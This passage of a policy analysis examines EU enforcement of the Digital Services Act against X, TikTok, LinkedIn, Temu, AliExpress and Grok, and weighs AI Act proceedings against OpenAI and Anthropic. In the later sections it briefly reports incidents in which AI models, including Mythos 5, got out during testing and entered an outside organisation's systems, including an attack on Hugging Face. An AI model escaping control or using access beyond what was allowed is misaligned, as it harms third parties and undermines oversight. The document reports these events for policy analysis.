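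In January 2024, the European Commission sent requests to 17 of the 19 services it had designated in April 2023, according to its *Commission sends requests for information to 17 Very Large Online Platforms* (2024). It left out Wikipedia and X, and was already investigating X's treatment of researchers. It asked the other services how they gave researchers access to public data, a routine check that did not imply any particular suspicion. This is the only request in the table for Google Maps, Google Shopping, Pinterest and Zalando.

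The smaller batches of requests usually followed a complaint or a scandal. In November 2025, for example, French authorities found childlike sex dolls for sale on Shein, a Chinese fashion marketplace. The Commission sent Shein a request on 26 November, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, and opened proceedings less than three months later. It would probably have looked into Shein even without the power to send requests. The high rate of proceedings in this group is therefore better evidence of which companies the Commission questions than of how a request affects a company's chances of facing proceedings.

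Proceedings can also start without a request. The Commission may open a case based on suspicions from its own monitoring or other reliable sources, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*. On a single day in May 2025, the Commission opened cases against four pornography sites. Three had received two requests each. The table contains no request to the fourth, XNXX, which became a very large platform only after the others had been sent their first requests.

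Much less is public about the 11 services that received requests but have not faced proceedings, because the Commission rarely explains what it thought of an answer. The Commission opened proceedings against Snapchat in March 2026, 28 months after first sending it a request, so a long silence does not rule out proceedings.

### X: a fine on different grounds

X received its first request on 12 October 2023, five days after Hamas attacked Israel. The European Commission's *The Commission sends request for information to X* (2023) explains that the Commission had received indications of illegal content and disinformation on the platform, including terrorist and violent content and hate speech. AFP reported that the request ran to 40 pages and that X had until 18 October to respond. X had until the end of the month to answer questions that did not concern the crisis. AFP also wrote that the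 Commission was "opening an investigation", but the Commission did not formally open one until two months later.

The Commission opened proceedings against X on 18 December. It relied on X's replies, the risk assessment X had submitted in September and the transparency report X had published in November, according to a summary of the announcement, *Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*. The replies may have strengthened the case, but X had to produce the other two documents regardless of the information requests.

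The Commission finished some parts of the investigation much sooner than others. In July 2024 it issued preliminary findings on X's blue checkmark, its advertising repository and researchers' access to data. In January 2025 it adopted a binding request for internal documents on X's recommender system, the software that decides which posts users see, and ordered X to preserve related documents. It imposed the €120 million fine on 5 December 2025. Bellissens (2026) notes in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* that the Commission based the amount on the gravity, duration and impact of the infringements.

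The fine was for transparency breaches, not terrorist content or disinformation, the subjects that had prompted the request. By early December 2026, more than three years after the request, the Commission had not announced preliminary findings on illegal content. The transparency breaches were much easier to prove than a failure to do enough about illegal posts, because anyone can check whether an advertising repository works.

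X then had to explain how it would comply. The Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, found X's plan inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). The Commission still accepted the plan on 15 July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out under closer supervision. The Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the plan as an important step for researchers and the public. If X meets the deadline, its advertising repository and researcher access will comply about three years after the Commission opened the case.

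### TikTok Lite: binding commitments in under four months

TikTok launched the TikTok Lite app in France and Spain in April 2024. Its rewards programme gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and users could exchange these points for shopping vouchers. The Commission worried that the programme could be addictive, especially for children, and that TikTok had not assessed this risk before the launch.

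| Date in 2024 | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 April | The Commission gives TikTok 24 hours to send its risk assessment |
| 22 April | It opens proceedings, issues a binding request and says it intends to suspend the programme |
| 24 April | TikTok suspends the programme itself |
| 5 August | The Commission makes TikTok's commitments binding |

TikTok promised to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the commitment. The case ended 110 days after the first request.

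The TikTok case moved unusually fast, partly because the programme was new and existed in only two countries, so TikTok gave up little by withdrawing it. The main legal question was also simple. TikTok needed a risk assessment from before the launch, and it missed the 24-hour deadline for sending one. The threat of suspension probably mattered more than the request, because TikTok stopped the programme two days after the Commission made the threat.

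The Commission's other cases against TikTok have moved far more slowly. In December 2025, it accepted commitments on advertising transparency in proceedings it had opened 22 months earlier. It has also issued five sets of preliminary findings against TikTok but has never fined it under the DSA. The latest findings, issued on 6 November 2026, concern a feed that may keep showing vulnerable users similar content about sadness or body image.

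### LinkedIn: a change without proceedings

LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, let advertisers target users partly by the groups they had joined. Civil society organisations complained that this could reveal sensitive characteristics, such as a user's faith or political views. The DSA bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses such data.

The Commission asked LinkedIn about the practice on 14 March 2024. LinkedIn then switched off the feature in the EU, and on 7 June Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge of the DSA, welcomed its announcement. The Commission opened no proceedings. LinkedIn did not admit to a breach and presented the change as a way to prevent a misunderstanding about how its advertising worked.

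The timing suggests that the request contributed to the change, although the complaint and the risk of bad publicity could have had the same effect. A count of proceedings and fines excludes cases like this one. Other cases probably never become public, because neither the company nor the Commission has a reason to announce that a setting was changed after questions from the Commission.

LinkedIn made no binding commitment, so if it reintroduced a similar feature, the Commission would have to start again. TikTok did make a binding commitment over TikTok Lite, so the Commission could act on a breach of the commitment itself. Separately, in December 2025, Ireland's media regulator began investigating whether LinkedIn users can easily report illegal content on the network.

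### Temu and AliExpress: requests, proceedings and fines

The two largest DSA fines went to online marketplaces that connect European buyers with sellers mostly based in China. The Commission sent each company two requests before opening proceedings.

| | AliExpress | Temu |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 6 November 2023 | 28 June 2024 |
| Second request | 18 January 2024 | 11 October 2024 |
| Proceedings | 14 March 2024 | 31 October 2024 |
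| First preliminary findings | 18 June 2025 | 28 July 2025 |
| Fine | €550 million, 20 July 2026 | €200 million, 28 May 2026 |

The Commission fined AliExpress for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. It said it relied on the company's risk assessments, information from third parties, its own investigation, and AliExpress's replies to the requests of 6 November 2023 and 18 January 2024. This is the clearest evidence that the Commission can use replies to early requests to support a fine. The January request was the one sent to 17 services, so even a reply to a routine letter can become evidence.

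One investigation can also lead to both commitments and a fine, as it did for AliExpress. On 18 June 2025, the Commission accepted AliExpress's commitments on matters such as tracing sellers and handling complaints. The same day, it issued preliminary findings on illegal products, which the commitments did not settle. Those findings led to the fine 13 months later.

The Commission fined Temu for failing to identify and assess the risks properly. In July 2025, it had reported that testers posing as ordinary customers had bought baby toys and small electronics on Temu that broke EU rules. It also criticised Temu's risk assessment for relying on general information about the industry instead of details about Temu's own marketplace. The Commission could therefore compare Temu's written answers with evidence from outside the company.

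The case continued after the fine. On 26 October 2026, the Commission accepted Temu's plan to correct its risk assessment. Three weeks later, it issued new preliminary findings that Temu's measures against illegal products were also inadequate, citing ineffective product checks, weak content moderation and an ineffective system for punishing sellers (*Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). If the Commission confirms these findings, it could fine Temu again.

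### Requests about generative AI

On 14 March 2024, the Commission asked Bing, Facebook, Google Search, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube how they were dealing with the risks of generative AI. These included false answers from chatbots, the rapid spread of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. Elections to the European Parliament were less than three months away, so the Commission set an earlier deadline, 5 April, for the questions about elections. The companies had until 26 April to answer the rest, which covered subjects such as illegal content, children and fundamental rights.

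The questions covered both platforms' and their users' use of AI. A company whose search engine had a built-in chatbot had to consider the chatbot's possible output, and a social media company had to consider AI-generated posts even if it offered no AI tools.

The Commission has not published an assessment of the replies. It has investigated five of the eight services, but it opened its first cases against X and TikTok before it sent the letters. No case appears to have centred on a generative AI tool until January 2026, when the Commission opened proceedings over Grok.

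Some of the same concerns have come up in broader cases. On 3 December 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Some used AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures and promote false investments. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission criticises Meta for not assessing this tactic sufficiently. The announcement does not mention the 2024 replies, so it is unclear whether they contributed to the findings. They could have helped the Commission establish what Meta already knew about deepfakes.

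#### Bing

On 17 May 2024, the Commission sent Microsoft a binding request for internal documents and data that the company had not provided in its first reply about Bing. The request concerned two AI features, Copilot in Bing and Image Creator by Designer. The Commission said that Bing might have breached the DSA, and it gave Microsoft until 27 May to answer or risk a fine.

The Commission has not published an outcome. It has not opened proceedings against Bing or fined Microsoft for failing to reply, and its table lists only one later step, the September 2025 request to several companies about financial scams. Microsoft probably handed over the missing documents, since the Commission had publicly threatened a fine and would have had an easy case if the company had not replied. It is not known whether the documents showed that Bing had managed its risks well.

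A binding request is the strongest kind the Commission can make under the DSA, but the one it sent to Microsoft produced no publicly visible result in two and a half years. The Commission may have decided that Microsoft had complied, or that the problem was less urgent after the elections. It may also have lacked the staff for another investigation.

#### Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok is built into X. The Commission asked X about generative AI in the March 2024 letters and again on 8 May, when it also asked about cuts to the platform's content moderation team. On 19 September 2025, it sent the request that is missing from its table. This one was about Grok itself and included questions on antisemitic posts the chatbot had published that summer.

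In late 2025 and early 2026, X's users found that Grok would alter photographs of real people to undress them or place them in sexual positions. Some of the victims were children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which spread on X.

The Commission opened new proceedings on 26 January 2026, about four months after the September request. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok before making its functions available in the EU. It also extended its 2023 investigation to cover X's switch to a recommender system based on Grok. The Commission said in its announcement, which IT-Online republished, that it would investigate "as a matter of priority".

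The January case was mainly a response to the sexualised images, most of which did not yet exist when the Commission sent its September questions about antisemitic posts. X's earlier answers may have helped the Commission act quickly, but the scandal is the more obvious reason for the short gap between request and proceedings. The request also did not prevent the scandal. X had known for months that the Commission was looking at Grok, and the chatbot still lacked effective safeguards.

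More than ten months after opening the case, the Commission had announced no preliminary findings. Vergnolle points out that X has published three annual risk reports, none of which assesses Grok as a possible risk. She argues that the chatbot is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. If a platform could leave out a chatbot because another company in the group makes it, the duty to assess risks would not cover one of the most powerful tools on the site. The DSA case concerns X as a platform, while xAI's duties as the developer of the underlying model fall under the AI Act.

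OpenAI may soon face similar questions. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, a week after it sent the first letters under the AI Act. The extra duties of this status begin four months after OpenAI is notified, so they should apply from around the end of the year. The Commission's table listed no DSA request to OpenAI as of 6 November.

### Is enforcement too slow?

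Members of the European Parliament and campaign groups have repeatedly complained about the pace of DSA enforcement, particularly while the first X case was open. The dates support their complaint. The Commission imposed its first fine more than two years after its first request. It opened its case against Meta in April 2024 and issued the preliminary findings on scam advertisements 31 months later, in December 2026. The Commission says Europeans saw these advertisements billions of times in the meantime.

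A platform can keep earning money from a feature throughout such a case, while its users remain exposed to the harm. The feature may also change before the Commission decides, so a decision about last year's recommender system may be of little use for this year's. This is a greater problem for AI features, which companies often replace within months.

Vergnolle criticises the strength of enforcement more than its speed. She asks what regulators can achieve on contested subjects such as disinformation if they cannot secure meaningful consequences over child sexual abuse material, which few people dispute is illegal. She also questions whether the EU needs new rules, such as its ban on AI "nudification" tools, when it has not vigorously enforced the existing ones. She adds that the US government is putting intense pressure on European regulators to scale back DSA enforcement. The public record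 cannot show how far this pressure has delayed any particular case.

The Commission denies that it has been slow. Replying to a member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen (2025) wrote in *Parliamentary question* that the Commission "has taken, and continues to take, swift and decisive action". She cited the proceedings it had opened, its requests for information, its orders to preserve data and its dialogues with companies. The Commission also notes in its announcements that the DSA sets no deadline for investigations. Their length depends on the complexity of the case, how well the company cooperates and how it uses its rights of defence.

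These constraints are real, but they explain the later stages better than the earlier ones. A company's rights of defence mostly begin with the preliminary findings, and the Commission took 18 months to reach its first preliminary findings on Facebook and Instagram.

When the Commission fined X in December 2025, Virkkunen told reporters that she expected later decisions to come faster. Of the two fines since then, Temu's came 19 months after proceedings opened, compared with almost 24 for X, but AliExpress's took 28 months. Both of these cases were arguably harder than X's, because the Commission had to judge whether the companies had managed risks well enough, not just whether they had met specific transparency rules.

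A case can also end usefully without a fine. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made binding Meta's commitments to make it easier for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. Meta has four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Users may gain more from this than from a fine that Meta could contest in court for years. But the commitments came 13 months after the preliminary findings and 31 months after the Commission opened the case, so negotiation was not quick here either.

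The Commission has reacted fastest when a problem was new, narrow and easy to stop, as with TikTok Lite. Its large investigations into how platforms assess and reduce risks, which make up most of its work under the DSA, have been slower.

The Commission began a formal evaluation of the DSA on 4 December 2026 and aims to finish it by November 2027. It is accepting comments until 22 January 2027. *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* lists subjects such as the range of services the law covers, its overlap with other laws and its complaint procedures. The list does not mention the speed of the Commission's investigations, but critics can raise it in their comments.

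## What makes enforcement after the AI requests more or less likely?

The Commission can follow up a request for information in similar ways under the AI Act and the DSA, but differences between the laws could make AI cases faster or slower. Enforcement also depends heavily on the AI Office's staff, the evidence it gets from outsiders, and political pressure to act and to hold back.

### How the AI Act compares with the DSA

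| Feature | AI Act: models | DSA | Effect on AI Act enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 30 questioned in August | 28 services, several with the same owner | Slower |
| Duties | Exact for training-data summaries, general for systemic risk | Exact for some transparency duties, general for systemic risk | Faster for summaries, little difference for risk |
| Code | One code covering all the main duties | Codes on narrower subjects, such as disinformation | Faster against signatories |
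| Access | Documents and the model itself | Documents, data, interviews and inspections | Faster for what a model can do, slower for what happened inside a company |
| Maximum fine | 3%, no clear daily penalties | 6%, plus daily penalties | Slower |
| Procedures | In force since August 2026 | More than three years of cases | Slower at first |

The AI Office probably has more companies to supervise than the Commission does under the DSA, which may make enforcement less likely. The DSA's strictest duties apply to 28 services, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, and Google and Meta each own several of them. National regulators also handle some DSA cases against large platforms, such as Ireland's investigation of LinkedIn, but they cannot enforce the rules for AI models. The AI Office could compensate by concentrating on the few companies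 with the most capable models.

Under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), some duties are much easier to check than others. A missing training-data summary should be about as easy to prove as the faults in X's advertising repository. The general duty to assess and reduce systemic risk resembles the DSA duties behind the Commission's slowest cases. However, Karathanasis's *The Regulatory Interplay Between the AI Act and the DSA* notes that the AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's capabilities and its spread through other products, while the DSA covers risks that arise from platforms. Testing in a laboratory whether a model can write malware is easier than establishing how a social media feed affected an election, which can't be rerun.

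The Code of Practice should speed up cases against its signatories, because the AI Office can start from the Code's specific deadlines and measures instead of the Act's general wording. It helps less against companies that refused to sign.

Access to models lets the AI Office check some answers itself, but the office has fewer ways to find out what a company's staff knew or did. The American broadcaster WSOC-TV reported that the Commission can interview AI companies' staff during investigations. That probably refers to the rules for AI systems, which have included inspection and sealing powers since July, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. The AI Office might therefore be able to inspect OpenAI's premises in a case about ChatGPT as a product, but not in a case about the model behind it.

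Lower fines give companies less reason to settle, and without clear daily penalties the Commission has less leverage over a company that stalls. It can threaten to take a model off the market, but companies are likely to believe that threat only in a serious case.

No court has ruled on the new procedures, so officials will probably take extra care before imposing a first fine. But they could still open a case quickly despite their inexperience. The Commission opened its first proceedings under the Digital Services Act, against X, two months after its first request under that law.

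OpenAI will soon be subject to both the AI Act and the DSA, because its extra DSA duties for ChatGPT are due to begin around January. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, sees the DSA as the main law for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, and the AI Act as necessary for the model itself. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that she wants the two enforcement teams to connect their risk assessments. That could avoid duplicate work, but the limits on sharing information between the two laws would make the assessments harder to connect.

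### The AI Office's staff

On 28 July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people. Two days later, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cited a Commission official as saying the office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. In late September, the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40, according to Uuk. The figures of 36, 38 and 40 probably describe the same unit at slightly different times.

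The safety and compliance teams together had 72 people. Even if all of them worked on the requests, there would be just over two people for each company that received a letter in August. They would have to read the replies, compare them with earlier filings and prepare any tests or proceedings. A single contested case against a large developer could occupy much of either team.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office. Soares reports that the expansion still depended on the EU's 2027 budget, although WSOC-TV described it as already under way. Even if the budget funds the posts, most of the new staff will probably arrive too late to help with the autumn replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

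### Outside expertise

The AI Office can draw on more technical knowledge than its staff numbers suggest. Besides its lead scientific adviser, it has the Scientific Panel, whose 60 members the Commission appointed for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who both helped write the Code's safety chapter.

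Most panel members work in academia, according to the European Commission. They can suggest questions and tests, as they did for the autumn requests, but they cannot replace full-time case staff. The panel can also ask the AI Office to make an information request if a third of its members, or 20 people, approve, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

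The Commission can also hire outside evaluators, though few qualified ones may be independent of the developers.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is another source of expertise. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September it was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This was probably not a formal evaluation under the AI Act, because the Commission said in December that it had sent the two companies only requests for information.

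ENISA's tests could still be useful to the AI Office, especially since Mythos 5 was one of the models that entered an outside organisation's systems. The tests might show how well the model can hack, but they could not show why Anthropic and its contractor had left an internet connection open.

### Evidence from employees and customers

The AI Office has three channels through which outsiders can report problems, but only two of them cover the duties of model providers.

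| Channel | Who can use it | Covers model providers' duties? | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Yes | Yes, if they wish |
| Downstream-provider channel | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model | Yes | No |
| General complaints tool | Any person or organisation | No, only certain AI systems | No |

The whistleblower tool may be most valuable for the questions about incidents. It has been open to employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies since late November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Someone who worked on a test could tell the AI Office when managers learned of a breach, which a company might leave out of its written reply. Officials can also ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning the person's name.

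Downstream providers can complain about alleged breaches of any of the duties in Articles 53 to 55. They must explain why they qualify to complain, give reasons for the complaint and provide enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

But a company may hesitate to complain about a supplier it depends on. PPC Land points out that the developer can access the file when defending itself, and that the Commission keeps personal data from the complaint for ten years after closing the case. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) recommends stronger protection for third parties who provide information. Its comments concern the draft rules for AI systems, but a company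 reporting a model provider has the same reason to worry.

None of the channels is designed for the victims of an escaped model. Hugging Face could use the downstream channel against OpenAI only if it had built an AI system on one of OpenAI's models. It could still write to the AI Office, but the Office would not have to treat the letter as a formal complaint.

The Commission does not appear to have published the number of reports it has received through these channels.

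### US objections and trade

The US government objects to international AI regulation, saying it would hold back innovation. Virkkunen responds that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. According to Uuk, President Donald Trump has also dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence as a "hoax".

The AI Act is also a source of conflict in trade talks between the US and the EU, along with the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (an EU law on competition in digital markets), according to PYMNTS, a news site covering payments and technology. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

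The first formal investigations under the AI Act would probably concern two American companies, so the Commission has reason to expect a similar reaction. That could make it delay an announcement or prefer a settlement. But no public evidence links the trade talks to a particular decision under the AI Act, and the Commission has continued its DSA cases against American platforms. Its requests to Chinese developers also help it answer accusations that it singles out American ones.

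The US midterm elections in November may have reduced the pressure a little. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. According to Uuk, the Financial Times reported that the EU hoped a weakened Trump would make a global agreement on AI more likely. But Trump is still president, so the threat of a trade dispute remains.

### The EU's own drive to simplify its rules

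Some of the pressure to treat AI companies leniently comes from inside Europe. In July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of major European companies asked the Commission to pause parts of the AI Act for two years, including duties for general-purpose models. They warned that "unclear, overlapping" rules could damage the EU's competitiveness. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports that the Commission did not agree to a general pause at that stage.

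Six days later, 52 organisations and experts asked the Commission to focus on enforcing the Act instead of reopening it, according to EDRi's *Open letter* (2025). More than 133 organisations and experts later objected to the planned amendments because they expected the changes to weaken protection for people, according to Amnesty International's *Open Letter*.

The amendments gave both sides part of what they wanted. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the rules for AI models. They also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content, and this ban has applied since 2 December, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

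Simplification has therefore not removed any of the Commission's powers over model providers, but it may affect how boldly the Commission uses them. The New York Times interviewed more than 20 people and found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement.

### Alarm after the summer's incidents

After the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, even politicians who would normally support the Commission criticized it. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like. He argued that the Commission's working methods do not suit such a fast-changing technology.

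Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. But EU officials said in July that OpenAI had told the Commission before publishing its account. If so, Benifei's complaint accurately describes how the public and Parliament learned of the attack, but not how the Commission did.

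Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier took a harder tone in September. He mentioned recalls and said that the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore", Cornelißen reports. After statements like that, the Commission would find it awkward to end the matter without a visible result.

Public alarm makes enforcement more likely, but it could also push the Commission towards the cases that are hardest to win. Most of the attention went to the incidents, which happened during testing and before the enforcement powers took effect. A case over a missing training-data summary would be much easier to win but would attract far less attention.

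### Arguments about how to use the powers

Campaigners want the Commission to act early and go beyond asking questions. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups sent von der Leyen and Virkkunen a letter urging them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the regime would lose credibility if the Commission never imposed penalties. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wants the AI Office to focus on the developers of the most capable models and examine risks without waiting for a major incident.

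The open letter to the European Council in November went further and asked the EU to follow the information requests with what Uuk's summary calls "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. It also called for the EU to check developers' claims itself and to support the international Technology Stability Board for AI that Canada has proposed.

Developers and business groups object that the rules are burdensome and unclear, and could expose trade secrets. Chief executives raised the burden and uncertainty in 2025, Meta gave legal uncertainty as a reason for not signing the Code, and xAI is fighting a Californian disclosure law over trade secrets.

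In response to concerns about burden, the Commission says companies can follow the Code instead of devising their own way of proving compliance. The signatories of the November letter add that stricter enforcement would benefit European companies. European businesses disagree on this. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, criticised Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack as "silence". But European companies that build products on Claude or GPT models would suffer if the Commission withdrew those models, which is a good reason to try less drastic measures first.

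The Commission can respond to concerns about secrecy by citing its duty to protect confidential information and the restrictions on who may read a case file. These rules address much of the concern that competitors could see a company's confidential information, but a company that hands over a model's weights also has to trust the Commission's own security.

The complaint that the law is unclear is harder to dismiss, particularly for testing, where the Commission has given several different reasons why the Act might apply. Campaigners can reply that the law will never become clearer if the Commission avoids every disputed case. That is a good reason to bring a test case, but a weaker reason to impose a large fine, since the company could not have known in advance whether the Act applied.

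The Commission says it wants a "constructive dialogue" with providers, and presents its formal powers as a fallback if cooperation fails. It has also insisted that the Act is strong enough to protect Europeans because companies that fail to manage their risks face heavy fines or even bans, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026).

The Commission's move from voluntary documents to formal requests with OpenAI and Anthropic fits this description. Campaigners can object that dialogue lets companies keep selling a model while they negotiate. But dialogue can produce a fix sooner than a case that takes years, as it did when LinkedIn changed its advertising under the DSA.

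### Will the Commission open proceedings?

There are few published predictions about OpenAI and Anthropic, and no forecaster appears to have put a probability on formal proceedings. The most specific is Bloomberg's report that proceedings could open in December or January, on the theory that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. Stanciuc notes that legal experts had already questioned in October whether the Act covers such research.

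The lawyers' doubts are a better reason to expect a long dispute than no proceedings. The Commission can open a case over a suspected breach without first settling what the testing exemption means. It can then look for evidence that the problem also affected released models, and close the case if it finds none.

The DSA record also makes proceedings look fairly likely. Most services that the Commission first questioned individually or in small groups later faced proceedings, and the median wait after the latest request was about 75 days. The second round of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic went out between 9 October and 24 November, so a similar wait would end between late December and early February, which roughly matches Bloomberg's timing. But the comparison rests on a small number of cases under a different law, and the AI Office has less experience and may have fewer staff available.

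Cornelißen considers a recall, the most drastic outcome, unlikely but no longer unthinkable. He advises companies that depend on one of these models to treat losing access to it in the EU as a low-probability risk and to try an alternative at least once.
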